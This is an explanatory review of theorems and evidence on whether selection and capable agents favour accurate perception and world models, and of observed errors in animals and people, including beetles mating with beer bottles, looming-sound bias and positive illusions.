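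Dalla Riva's formula explains why one of the three-percept groupings is better than the other. Suppose each digit is the state's value in one of the two tasks. States 00 and 01 differ in one task out of two, so D is 1/2, and merging them produces a loss of (1/4 × 1/4) / (1/2) × 1/2, or 1/16. States 00 and 11 differ in both tasks, so D is 1 and the loss doubles to 1/8. An animal that has to merge two states should therefore choose a pair that differs in only one digit.

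If finer distinctions carry no penalty, splitting a group of states never lowers the best possible score, because an animal that can tell two states apart can still respond to them in the same way. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues counted how often splitting raises that score, using both digit tasks and a third task of judging whether the digits differ. The finer grouping had a higher best score in 90 of 135 comparisons and the same score in the other 45.

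### Distinctions that no task uses

In 2012, Hoffman and Manish Singh considered whether an encoding that serves more fitness functions would become more veridical. Berke and colleagues report that the pair saw "no principled reason why" it should, but said the question would stay open until someone developed detailed mathematical models. Berke and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Hoffman's group had not followed up with such models.

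Dalla Riva presents the theorem as an answer to this conjecture. If an animal has one fixed encoding and enough percepts, every task that gives two states different values creates pressure to keep them distinct. But Hoffman and Singh were right that this pressure does not favor truth for its own sake. If nothing a frog does depends on which of two mosses grows beside a pool, an encoding that merges the mosses works as well as one that separates them, and the distinction can disappear by chance. A bat and a monkey in the same canopy face different tasks, so each could have ecologically veridical percepts and still miss distinctions that the other perceives.

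The theorem also does not bear on Hoffman's claim about space and time, because it applies to any set of states and would hold even in a world without salinity or pools. For an animal with enough percepts, it rules out any encoding that merges states differing in ways relevant to its tasks. Anderson thought that nobody could ask for much more, since we cannot compare percepts with the world as it is in itself. He proposed judging perception by whether it groups things in the same way as some other method of measurement, a test Hoffman rejects.

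## Proofs that flexible agents must model their world

An animal could distinguish every kind of pool and still be unable to predict what would happen if it jumped in. To predict that, it needs a world model, which is information inside the animal from which one could work out how its actions change its surroundings. Several theorems are meant to show that any sufficiently capable agent must have a world model, whether it evolved or was built.

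### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these theorems comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that a brain must model its environment to the extent that it is good at keeping its owner alive. A regulator keeps an outcome the same by responding to disturbances. In one of their examples, a hunter's brain has to adjust for wind, light and the angle of a pheasant's flight so that the shot hits. They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero when the outcome never varies and rises as outcomes become more mixed.

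Suppose a frog keeps the salt in its body steady by responding to the water around it. If it had two responses to brackish water that led to different salt levels, it could make its outcomes less varied by shifting toward the response whose outcome was already more common. In any one kind of water, then, the best regulator uses only responses that lead to the same outcome. One such response is enough, so the simplest of the best regulators has one fixed response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model of the system for that reason. They concede that other regulators could do just as well without being models, but call these needlessly complex.

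This is a very weak sense of "model". John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, pointed out in 2021 that the fixed response could be the same for every state. A frog that did the same thing in all water would then count as a model of its pond. Low entropy is also a poor measure of success, since a regulator that killed the frog every time would give an entropy of zero. According to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, people still dispute whether the 1970 paper proves the claim in its title.

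Wentworth repaired the theorem in stages. In his "little less silly" version, the regulator has only imperfect evidence about the system, and its best response depends on the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the possible states. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to outcomes that are partly random. In Wentworth's strongest version, the "Gooder Regulator" theorem, the regulator must store a summary of its evidence before it learns which task it will face. If the tasks are varied enough that any difference in the probabilities would matter to at least one of them, the summary has to preserve those probabilities. For example, a frog that explores a pool before it knows whether it will need food, a mate or a hiding place must remember what bears on all three.

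### Decisions after the world has changed

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent must know to keep deciding well when conditions change. Their agent makes a single decision based on some observations, and its payoff depends on the decision and the state of the environment. The decision does not alter the environment, as when a doctor sorts patients by risk.

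The environment consists of variables linked by cause and effect. A shift might fix one variable at a certain value, or change it by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as adding a constant. Shifts can also be mixtures, in which each of several changes occurs with some probability. The agent learns which shift has occurred but has no chance to practice under the new conditions. Its regret is

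regret = best possible expected payoff − the agent's expected payoff

Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent has zero regret under all such shifts, its choices are almost always enough to work out the full causal structure and the probabilities of every variable that influences the payoff. If its regret is small, its choices are enough to work out an approximate version, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret.

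The method is to vary the probabilities of two interventions until the agent changes its choice. Suppose a frog can lay its eggs in a new pool, for a payoff of 10 if the water stays fresh and 0 if it turns salty, or in a safe pool for a payoff of 4. We tell the frog that we will make it rain with probability m and otherwise make the new pool salty. If q is the probability that the new pool stays fresh when we make it rain, its expected payoff is 10 × m × q. We raise m from zero. If a frog that always picks the higher expected payoff switches to the new pool at m = 0.5, then 10 × 0.5 × q = 4, so q is 0.8.

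Next we repeat the test but prevent rain instead of causing it. If the frog now switches at m = 0.8, the pool has only a 0.5 chance of staying fresh without rain, so rain helps to keep it fresh. If rain and freshness were correlated only because both depended on the season, the frog would have switched at the same point in both tests. The frog's choices between two pools are therefore enough to distinguish cause from correlation.

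We learn less from an imperfect frog. If its regret could be as high as 0.5, we could infer from a switch at m = 0.5 only that q was between 0.7 and 0.9, and we could miss a weak effect of rain.

Few animals could pass such a test, since the agent must cope with changes to every variable that affects its payoff. Animals also receive no description of what has changed. Richens and Everitt reply that unannounced changes are harder to handle than announced ones, so they require at least the same knowledge. Their proof does not cover decisions that alter the environment, but according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to some sequences of such decisions.

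### Ten leaps at a lily pad

Animals mostly act to change their situation. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) therefore considers an agent that moves through a finite set of states. The probability of each possible next state is fixed and depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.

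The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step, or eventually. More complex goals string these together in order or offer a choice between sequences, as when a robot must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal up to some depth n,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

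where δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best. They then recover the transition probabilities by offering the agent choices between goals.

Suppose a frog on a rock leaps toward a lily pad, reaches it with probability 0.7, and can always return to the rock. It must leap the same way each time, so it cannot miss on purpose. We offer it two goals. It can croak and then make ten leaps of which at most six reach the pad, or it can blink and then make ten leaps of which more than six reach the pad. Croaking and blinking do nothing except reveal which goal the frog has chosen. We then repeat the offer with other numbers in place of six:

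| Number in the offer | Chance of at most that many landings | Chance of more | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blink |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blink |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Croak |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Croak |

Someone who knew nothing about the leap could estimate its success rate by watching a perfect frog choose. If the frog blinks at six, the success rate must be at least about 0.65, and if it croaks at seven, the rate must be at most about 0.74. A frog with a failure rate of up to 20% might sometimes choose the slightly worse goal, which would widen the range to between 0.62 and 0.76.

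For their general bound, Richens and colleagues estimate the probability as the switching point divided by the number of attempts, here 7/10. If p is the true probability, then

error ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Ten leaps give a depth of 21, because each leap adds two sub-goals and the opening signal adds one. With a success rate of 0.7 and a failure rate of 20%, the error is at most 0.16 at depth 21, 0.05 at depth 201 and 0.016 at depth 2,001. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it maintains the same relative performance on deep enough goals.

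The bound is much less useful for rare events. For an event with a 1% chance, the possible error at depth 201 is about 0.011, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. A rare heron attack could matter more to a frog than a thousand ordinary leaps, but this theorem would not guarantee that the frog knew such attacks were possible.

Cifuentes (2026) found in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that simpler choices are enough. We could offer the frog a choice between landing on the pad several times in a row and missing it once. Three landings in a row have a probability of 0.7³, or 0.34, which is higher than the 0.3 chance of a miss. Four have a probability of 0.24, which is lower. A perfect frog would therefore choose three landings over a miss, but not four. From those two choices alone,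 we could infer that its success rate is between 0.68 and 0.72.

### Why a short-sighted agent escapes

An agent that cares only about the next state needs no such knowledge. The frog should leap if leaping is more likely than walking to get it onto the pad, whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't learn anything about the size of any transition probability from the choices of a perfect short-sighted agent. They do this by imagining a world in which every action has the same effects, so that any choice is optimal, whatever those effects are.

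Longer goals require more knowledge because the agent has to compare how likely different sequences of outcomes are. A frog deciding whether three landings are more likely than one miss needs to know roughly how often it lands, which it can't get from a ranking of its actions.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 600, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.155 for the least experienced agents to 0.031 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. But because the researchers had built the agents to plan with an explicit model, the experiment tests only whether the procedure can recover a model,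 not whether a capable agent needs one.

### A model in the behavior or in the head?

The theorem is about an agent's policy, the rule that links its situation and goal to an action. Richens and colleagues say that the policy contains the information in a world model, but they do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense. A frog could inherit a separate response to each offer about the lily pad. We could work out the success rate from the whole list of responses, even if no single part of the frog's brain represented it.

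One reply is that no brain could store a response to every goal. The number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that a flexible agent would have to calculate its responses from something more compact. This is a good argument about agents that can handle all of those goals, but Richens and colleagues need only about n of them to recover one probability, and a brain could store that many responses. Behavior on the test goals alone therefore cannot show how an agent carries the information, which is one reason researchers also look inside trained networks.

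*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* raises a different difficulty. In both proofs, the agent receives a label for its task or for the shift that has occurred, and we recover the model by changing that label. An animal gets no such label and has only its own experience, so any model it has must be in its memory.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose two frogs are looking at the same still water. One saw a heron land a minute ago and has an 80% chance of being attacked, while the other saw no heron and has a 20% chance. A frog that forgot what it saw would have to make the same bet about an attack in both situations. If the situations were equally common, it would be right half the time, whereas a frog that remembered could be right 80% of the time. A frog that does nearly as well as possible must therefore have a memory that distinguishes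 the two histories.

### When agents are imperfect or cannot see everything

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents that choose actions based only on the current state and goal. They prove that if such an agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 100% there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which it does worse than that rate allows. An imperfect agent of this kind therefore cannot satisfy the 2025 assumption at every depth with a single failure rate.

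Lu and colleagues respond by testing one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on whether a particular transition succeeds, its choices reveal the odds of that transition, even if it gets other things wrong. The tester must know the true odds in advance, so the test can confirm that an agent is right but can't be used to learn the odds from an agent in an unfamiliar world. Nayebi instead assumes only that the agent does well on average over the test goals, and shows that it must then have a model that is accurate on average, even if it sometimes acts at random.

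Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that cannot see which state they are in, and admits that the result is strange, because it holds even if all states look the same. It holds because the goals refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. In the proof, the agent's best strategy after its first choice is to wander at random, which works only because it has unlimited time. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the result false, and that an agent whose goals concerned only its observations might not need to know the real probabilities.

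Goals about unseen states are less strange for organisms, since a frog's eggs can fail to hatch whether or not the frog can perceive what went wrong. But it is unreasonable to assume that any animal has unlimited time.

Nayebi handles limited observation differently, by having the agent bet on what it will observe. Simple bets are not enough to recover the agent's probabilities, because a frog should bet on an attack whether the chance is 60% or 90%. We would have to let it choose between betting on the attack and entering lotteries with various known chances of winning, and see at what chance of winning it switched.

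None of this settles the dispute over Donald Hoffman's theory. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can tell all the states apart from the start, so it cannot explain why selection would give an animal that ability. It also leaves open what the states are like. An agent can be right about what its actions lead to and still be wrong about what the things around it are, as with the house in the video game and Plantinga's tribe.

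### What organisms need to model

Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could explain how rich world models arose in nature. Some biologists and psychologists attribute these models to the demands of social life or uncertain food supplies. Richens and colleagues think simple choices between routes or goals might have been enough if animals had to choose correctly the first time to survive.

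That is possible, but the theorem requires good performance on many deep goals, and there is no obvious reason why an ancestral frog would have needed a goal such as landing on a lily pad more than six times in ten. Shorter goals require much less accuracy. At depth 5, even a perfect agent's choices are guaranteed to reveal a success rate of 0.7 only to within about 0.32. An animal with a few fixed goals in a stable environment could manage with inherited responses that encode very little about the effects of its actions.

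Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions that never affect whether it meets its goals, much as Dalla Riva found for fixed encodings. Lu and colleagues add that success often depends on a few critical steps, and that an agent can be completely wrong about the rest and still succeed. Selection should therefore favor accuracy about whether a leap from the bank will reach deep water before a heron strikes, but perhaps not about the ripples afterward.

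The theorems apply best to animals that take on new goals during their lives, especially people. Someone who can carry out almost any request in a kitchen must know roughly what its knives, taps and burners do, however they learned it. The same person may not know how the gas reaches the burner, and the theorems don't imply that they must, unless they can achieve some goal that depends on it.

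## Observed errors in animals and people where mistakes differ in cost

Researchers can use models to work out which errors would benefit an organism, but they need fieldwork and experiments to find out which errors organisms make. When they observe an error, the organism may perceive the world wrongly, or it may perceive the world well enough and lean toward the safer action. The error may also come from how they measured it.

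### Beetles and beer bottles

In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny with small bumps near the base, much like a female's wing cases. According to KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), which quotes the report, the two men first found three males on three bottles. They then set out four bottles on open ground, and two of them attracted beetles within half an hour. In all, six males mounted bottles. None left until the researchers removed them, and one held on while ants bit his genitals.

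Donald Hoffman often uses these beetles to illustrate his theory that perception hides the truth. But a male that detects something large, brown, shiny and bumpy has detected real properties of the bottle. The male's mistake is to treat those properties as signs of a female. We cannot tell from his behavior whether he perceives the bottle as a female or only responds to those properties by reflex.

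Selection favored a coarse cue that worked well before people littered the area with bottles. Suppose that in one season a male approached 20 females and one dead leaf. About 95% of his approaches would be correct. If he also approached 20 bottles, the figure would fall to 49%, though the beetle himself had not changed. The mistake doesn't benefit him either, since mating with a bottle produces no offspring. The beetle is therefore a poor example of selection favoring error.

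### Insects that take glass for water

Biologists call it an ecological trap when a human change makes a cue that once led animals to a benefit lead them to prefer a harmful option. The best-studied traps involve polarized light, whose waves vibrate mostly in one plane. More than 300 species of aquatic insects find water by the polarized light it reflects. Natural water polarizes 30% to 70% of the light it reflects, but asphalt, glass and car paint commonly polarize 80% to 99%, so they can attract insects more strongly than a pond does. *Polarized vision in the eyes of the most effective predators*, a review of research on dragonflies and damselflies, describes pairs of dragonflies laying eggs on the green hood of a parked car.

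Experiments have identified polarization as the cue by changing it. In *Horsefly reactions to black surfaces*, a matte black surface did not attract horseflies, but the same surface under glass did. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* describes solar panel covers that copy the fine texture of rose petals. Horseflies and mayflies, which often land on smooth panels, almost ignored the textured ones. The insects evidently detect polarization correctly but wrongly treat it as a sign of water. Before there were roads and windows, insects almost never needed to tell water from glass.

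Polarizing surfaces do not attract every species. For *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) set out four kinds of tray at 20 sites in western Mexico. Two were painted green and polarized about 80% of the light they reflected, and two had a steel lining and polarized about 20%. One tray of each color held water and the other was dry. The researchers recorded 136 dragonflies and damselflies at the trays, all but six male. Most of the species living nearby showed no interest. Of the four most common species at the trays, only one, a damselfly, seemed to prefer the green trays, and the evidence for that was weak.

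Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues suggest that the traps may do too little harm for selection to act strongly, that selection may already have removed the most susceptible insects, or that dragonflies also check things like temperature and smell. It is hard to choose between these explanations because each tray stood half a meter from natural water, so most visitors had probably found water already and had little need for a cue that works from far away. The trays also posed a danger that had little to do with polarization. The dry trays averaged about 42°C, and the only dead insects, including seven female beetles, were on the dry steel one, which polarized light weakly.

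### Needless escapes

The smoke-detector principle concerns mistakes that do little harm, unlike the beetles' mistake with bottles, and it predicts that animals will often flee when there is no danger. To measure how often they do, an observer would have to know what startled the animal, whether a predator was there, and how many similar sights and sounds the animal ignored. Field researchers more often walk toward an animal and record how close they get before it leaves. The researcher means no harm, so every escape is a kind of false alarm, but this method measures how early animals flee, not how often they flee needlessly.

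In optimal escape theory, an animal weighs the risk of staying against what it would lose by leaving, as the frog does when deciding whether to dive. Samia and Blumstein (2015), in *Birds Flush Early and Avoid the Rush*, tested whether birds leave soon after they notice someone approaching because watching a possible predator takes attention away from activities such as feeding. Using data on 178 species from two continents, they found that this explained escape behavior in 79% of the species. A bird may do best to leave early even if it judges the danger correctly, so early flight is weak evidence that birds overestimate danger.

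*Contagious fear* reports that escape behavior in European birds increases with flock size. A bird in a large flock is less likely to be caught by a predator, which by itself would make it safer to wait before fleeing. But a large flock also has more birds watching for danger, and one nervous bird may set off the rest. The distance at which a flock takes off may therefore be a poor measure of how dangerous the average member thinks the intruder is.

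Evidence from honeybees comes closer to testing whether an animal's caution depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Most disturbances near a hive, such as a falling branch, are harmless, and a bee that stings may die. In the model from *Honeybee communication during collective defence is shaped by predation*, bees that meet more false alarms start out less ready to sting, but become about as aggressive as other bees once enough alarm pheromone builds up. Experiments on real bees show a similar rise in aggression as the pheromone builds up. In both the model and signal detection theory, rarer attacks call for a higher threshold for stinging.

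The observations match the prediction only in the direction of the errors. As with panic and pain, researchers seldom have the measurements to tell whether the rate of false alarms is the best one. An animal could also learn which disturbances are harmless. Observations like these can show that errors lean toward the less harmful mistake, but they can seldom show that selection produced this pattern because of the difference in harm.

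### Approaching sounds

People tend to expect approaching objects to arrive sooner than they do. This looming bias is the most thoroughly studied candidate for a built-in safety margin in humans. *Judging time-to-passage of looming sounds* (Silva, Lamas and colleagues, 2017) reviews the early evidence. In a 1990 study by Schiff and Oldak, people watched a vehicle approach until it disappeared, then pressed a button when they thought it would have reached them. They pressed 20% to 40% too early, and the error was larger when they only heard the vehicle. In 84% of trials in a 1993 study, listeners expected a passing car to arrive sooner than it did.

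If the bias is a safety margin, people who need more time to get out of the way should have a larger bias. *Strength and Physical Fitness Predict the Perception of Looming Sounds* (Neuhoff, Long and Worthington, 2012) found that less fit listeners responded sooner to approaching sounds. Error management theory predicts this pattern, but people who move slowly could also have learned over their lifetimes to start early.

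Newborns have had far less time to learn than adults, and *Cortical signatures of auditory looming bias show cue-specific adaptation* (Ignatiadis, Baier and colleagues, 2024) compared brain activity in 71 sleeping newborns and 28 adults. The newborns' brains responded more strongly to approaching sounds than to receding ones when the sounds changed in loudness, but not when the only cue was the way the outer ear filters sound, which babies can hardly learn before birth. Adults' brains showed the bias with either cue. The researchers conclude that the bias is partly innate and partly learned, but changes in loudness reach the womb, so the newborns had some experience of them. A stronger brain response also shows only that approaching sounds get priority, not that people hear them as nearer or faster than they are.

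Several results that look like overestimates only compare approaching sounds with receding ones. In *Looming sounds are perceived as faster than receding sounds*, Neuhoff (2016) had 80 people listen over headphones to a simulated moving source and estimate its speed. After three exclusions, the average estimate was 39 miles per hour for approaching sounds and 32 for receding ones. The difference was moderate for close sounds (0.47 standard deviations) and small for distant ones (0.15). In a second experiment, each of 200 people heard sounds from only one direction and distance. Estimates were again higher for approaching sounds, but direction accounted for only about 2% of the variation. The true speeds averaged 45 miles per hour, so listeners underestimated both kinds of sound but were more accurate for approaching ones. Neuhoff notes that people generally give low figures when they estimate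 speed in words, and so relies only on the difference.

A more direct test did not support the safety margin. Merz, Förster and colleagues (2026), in *No error on the side of safety*, played tones that rose or fell by 15 decibels, followed a quarter of a second later by a steady tone. Listeners said whether the steady tone was as loud as the end of the first one. If people hear approaching sounds as closer than they are, a rising tone should seem to end louder than it does. The researchers scored errors from −1 to 1, with overestimates of the final loudness positive and underestimates negative. With 30 listeners, the average was −0.27 for rising tones and −0.29 for falling ones. A second experiment with 32 listeners corrected for errors that people also make about unchanging tones. The score was then 0.01 for rising tones, or almost no error, and −0.41 for falling ones.

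Merz and colleagues propose that people expect things to change at a moderate speed, and that this expectation distorts what they hear. Approaching sounds attract more attention, so the expectation would affect them less, though the researchers have not yet tested this. Their experiments also do not rule out a bias that arises after perception, because a listener could hear the final loudness correctly and still press a button early.

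Early responses can also have causes other than a safety margin. In *Visual, auditory, and audiovisual time-to-collision estimation among participants with age-related macular degeneration*, people expected louder vehicles to arrive sooner, which suggests that they use loudness to judge roughly how near a vehicle is. This is unsafe with a quiet car because the car seems farther away. In *Temporal context shapes multicue integration in auditory time-to-contact judgments*, Bollini, Campus and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to predict when a sound moving sideways would reach a target. When the sounds took one to two seconds to arrive and people had both motion and timing cues, they responded 89 milliseconds late on average. When the sounds took three to six seconds, they tended to respond early. A fixed safety margin would make people respond early in both cases, though they might not need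 one for a sound moving sideways, which poses no threat of collision.

Silva and colleagues found no clear bias when they used white noise in their own experiment. Their six listeners accurately judged when the sound would pass them, and earlier studies of loudness had also found no bias for noise. Defenders of the safety margin reply that noise usually comes from harmless things such as wind and rain, but an animal charging through undergrowth is noisy too. Studies have firmly established that people perceive approaching and receding sounds differently, but the evidence that people hear approaching sounds as nearer or faster than they are is much weaker.

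### Heights seen from above

People also tend to judge a drop to be greater when looking down than when looking up. *Conditions under which Arousal Does and Does Not Elevate Height Estimates* describes an experiment in which fewer than 70 people looked at arousing or neutral pictures, then estimated the height of a balcony either from the top or from below. Position had a large effect (η² = 0.28, where 0 means no effect), with higher estimates from the top. Arousal had a smaller effect (0.08), and the people who looked down after seeing arousing pictures gave the highest estimates.

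The pattern fits evolved navigation theory, which holds that a distance looks longer when it is more dangerous to cross. Its supporters predicted that people would overestimate vertical surfaces, and found that people judged them to be up to 51% longer than equal horizontal ones. *Learning and Exposure Affect Environmental Perception Less than Evolutionary Navigation Costs* compares this theory with a learning account, which predicts that people should become more accurate as they gain experience of a surface and that danger should make little difference. The results favored navigation costs, as the title indicates. This is evidence against one kind of learning explanation, but it does not show that selection produced the illusion.

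Part of the difference between estimates from the top and the bottom could also arise if viewers mistakenly report the vertical distance from their eyes instead of the balcony's height. If a balcony is 8 meters high and a viewer's eyes are 1.6 meters above their feet, that distance is 9.6 meters at the top and 6.4 at the bottom, which would make the estimate from the top 50% higher. An experiment has to rule this out, although the mistake would not explain why arousing pictures raised the estimates.

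Fear might make heights look taller, but the evidence is uneven. *Fear Similarly Alters Perceptual Estimates of and Actions over Gaps* reports that people with a lasting fear of heights reliably give higher estimates of height, while momentary fear has this effect in only some experiments. In one pair of experiments, frightened people gave higher estimates in only one of the two. A lasting fear could make heights look taller, but seeing heights as taller might also lead people to fear them. Fear would also keep someone away from the edge of a balcony even if they saw its height accurately, so it is unclear why selection would need to distort perception as well.

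### Men's judgments of sexual interest

Research on men's overestimation of women's sexual interest began after the psychologist Antonia Abbey and some friends chatted with two men at a bar and had to leave the table because the men misread their friendliness. *The Relationship Between Men's Self-Perceived Attractiveness and Ratings of Women's Sexual Intent* retells the story and gives the usual error-management explanation, that missing a chance to mate is a serious loss for men. The theory also predicts that women will underestimate men's interest in commitment, because trusting a partner who then leaves harms them more than doubting one who would stay.

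In 1982, Abbey published the first laboratory demonstration that men see more sexuality in social interactions than women do, and many studies have since found the same difference. *Instrumental Flirting* summarizes a meta-analysis by La France and colleagues that found it in face-to-face interactions. The difference appeared in ratings of men as well as women. A general tendency among men to see social life in sexual terms would explain this at least as well as a mechanism that keeps men from missing potential mates.

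The correct answer is also hard to establish. If men rate a woman's interest at 5 out of 10 and women rate it at 3, men may be overestimating it, women may be underestimating it, or the two groups may be using the scale differently. Asking the woman helps only if she reports her interest frankly. The unequal consequences of overestimating and underestimating interest should matter when someone decides whether to approach her, but a laboratory rating doesn't involve that decision.

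Speed-dating comes closer to real decisions, because each person can report both their own interest and what they think the other person feels. In *The Role of Emotion Projection, Sexual Desire, and Self-Rated Attractiveness*, Samara, Roth and Kret (2021) used speed-dating to examine whether people project their own interest onto their partners. If they do, and if men are interested in more of the people they meet, men will overestimate interest more often even though both sexes make the same kind of mistake. A May 2026 review, *Overperceiving desire, underestimating age*, lists other alternatives to the evolutionary explanation, including limited attention to ambiguous cues such as smiles, and media influence.

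*Love Through a Distorted Lens* (2026) found that women, too, can read romance into neutral encounters between a man and another woman. The researchers think these women project their own tendencies onto other women. A woman watching such an encounter has no mating opportunity to miss, so the costs that error management theory relies on cannot directly explain her mistake.

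## Studies of overconfidence, positive illusions and self-deception

People also misjudge themselves, and some psychologists think this benefits them. If so, selection might have favored some false beliefs themselves, and not merely a cautious rule that sometimes produces false beliefs. In *The evolution of misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) searched for beliefs favored in this way by sorting misbeliefs by cause and then eliminating candidates.

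### What would count as an adaptive misbelief

Some misbeliefs come from a breakdown in the processes that form beliefs. McKay and Dennett describe FE, a patient with dementia who took his own reflection for a stranger. He had trouble recognizing faces, but many people with that problem still know who is in the mirror. Researchers therefore suspect that FE had a second fault, which stopped him from rejecting an absurd explanation of what he saw.

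Other misbeliefs, such as believing a skilled liar's story, are by-products of a mind that works normally. McKay and Dennett compare by-products to the car mirror that makes the traffic behind look farther away than it is. The driver benefits from the mirror's wide view, but not from the error about distance. They count a smoke detector's false alarms as by-products too, since a detector that caught every fire without false alarms would be better.

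To count as adaptive in itself, a misbelief has to be a real belief, come from a normally working mind, and benefit the person who holds it. Most candidates fail to meet these conditions. Errors on the side of caution, for example, may reflect a policy for action rather than a belief. A false belief in a sugar pill seems a stronger candidate because it can help a patient recover, but the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggests that this response is a by-product of a system that evolved to respond to real help. In his account, the body saves its resources during an illness until there are signs that help has come, and in the past those signs were mostly reliable.

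McKay and Dennett also leave out religious belief. In one experiment, people who had unscrambled sentences containing words such as "God" gave more money to a stranger. But words such as "civic" and "contract" had a similar effect, so the generosity may not have depended on belief in a watchful god.

The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown use the term "positive illusions" for unrealistically favorable views of oneself, one's control over events and one's future. McKay and Dennett extend the idea to loved ones. In one study, 95% of people rated their partner above the average partner on qualities such as intelligence and warmth. In another, 86% of parents thought their child had more good qualities than the average child. Such beliefs might keep couples together and parents devoted.

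McKay and Dennett also cite a study of gay men who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier, in the 1980s. Those who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months sooner than those who scored low. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, time since diagnosis, symptoms and the men's own reports of their health. However, the men were not randomly assigned to these groups, and some may have accepted that they were dying because they noticed a decline that the questionnaires did not record.

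Even in these cases, the benefit does not depend on the belief being false. A father who thinks his daughter is brilliant will look after her just as well if he is right. McKay and Dennett therefore expect selection to produce a tendency to hold certain beliefs whatever the evidence, rather than a mechanism for producing false beliefs. They think such cases are rare and true beliefs are usually more useful.

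### Are the beliefs false?

*Illusion and Well-Being*, Taylor and Brown's 1988 review, made positive illusions one of the best-known ideas in social psychology. According to *Positive Illusions and Well Being Revisited* (1994), their reply to critics, the model grew out of Taylor's research with cancer patients. In the 1988 review, they combined that research with laboratory findings on biased judgment and concluded that positive illusions are very common and are associated with the usual signs of mental health.

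In a commentary on McKay and Dennett's article, Kruger, Chan and Roese question whether positive illusions are the norm. The best-known example of such illusions comes from a survey of 828,516 American high-school students taking a college entrance test. Seventy percent rated themselves above average in leadership and only 2% below. A quarter placed themselves in the top 1% for getting along with others. The students may have wanted to impress the organization testing them, and those who take the test may really be better leaders than those who don't. Kruger and colleagues accept that the effect remains after correcting for these problems, but point out that it reverses when the task is hard. People overrate their ability relative to others at riding a bicycle and underrate it at programming a computer. Students thought they were more likely than their peers to live past 70, but less likely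 to live past 100.

The economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra showed in *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011) that most people can also conclude, without any error in reasoning, that they are probably better than average. Suppose that half of all drivers are careful and have a 10% chance of an accident each year, while the other half are careless and have a 50% chance. After a year, 70 drivers in every 100 have had no accident, and 45 of those 70 are careful. If drivers know nothing else about their own skill, each of the 70 should estimate a 64% chance of being in the better half. In a survey with only the question "Are you better than average?", 70% of drivers would say yes.

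This cannot explain every result, since a quarter of students cannot all be right to feel sure that they are in the top 1%. The general tendency to rate oneself above average is also well established. Zell and colleagues' (2020) meta-analysis, *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, combined 291 samples with more than 950,000 people and found an average effect of 0.78 standard deviations. The effect was smaller among East Asians than among European Americans. Dweck uses such cultural differences to argue that selection made infants ready to pick up the beliefs around them and did not build in the illusions themselves.

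The philosopher Owen Flanagan doubts that every positive illusion is a belief. The boxer Muhammad Ali announced before a fight that he would beat Joe Frazier, but he may only have been trying to unsettle Frazier. Two tennis players who each believe they *can* win are both right. McKay and Dennett answer that both players often believe they *will* win, in which case one of them is wrong.

The philosopher Keith Frankish suggests a way to tell whether someone believes a flattering view of their abilities or only treats it as true for practical reasons, as a lawyer may treat a client as innocent. If they give up the view when there is a large reward for accuracy, they had probably only adopted it as a policy.

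### Feeling well and being liked

Randall Colvin and Jack Block replied to Taylor and Brown in 1994 with *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental Health?*, which disputed their logic and evidence. A year later, Colvin, Block and David Funder tested the idea by comparing people's descriptions of their own personalities with descriptions by trained examiners or friends. In two long-running studies, self-enhancers, who described themselves more favorably than the observers did, had poorer social skills and more psychological problems five years before and five years after the comparison.

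These results depend on treating the observers as correct. If a man is unpopular for some unrelated reason, his friends may rate him harshly, and he will look like a self-enhancer even if his opinion of himself is modest. Studies that use only self-reports can be biased in the opposite direction, because some people give favorable answers to whatever a questionnaire asks. Zell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 between rating oneself above average and being satisfied with life. If the habit of answering favorably accounted for a third of the variation in each rating, it would produce that correlation even if illusions had no effect on satisfaction.

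Replication Index, a blog on psychological research, makes this objection to a meta-analysis that supported Taylor and Brown. It also discusses a study in which positive illusions were much more strongly related to people's own ratings of their well-being than to ratings by people close to them. Either the people closest to us can't see the benefits of illusions, or much of the correlation comes from the use of self-report questionnaires.

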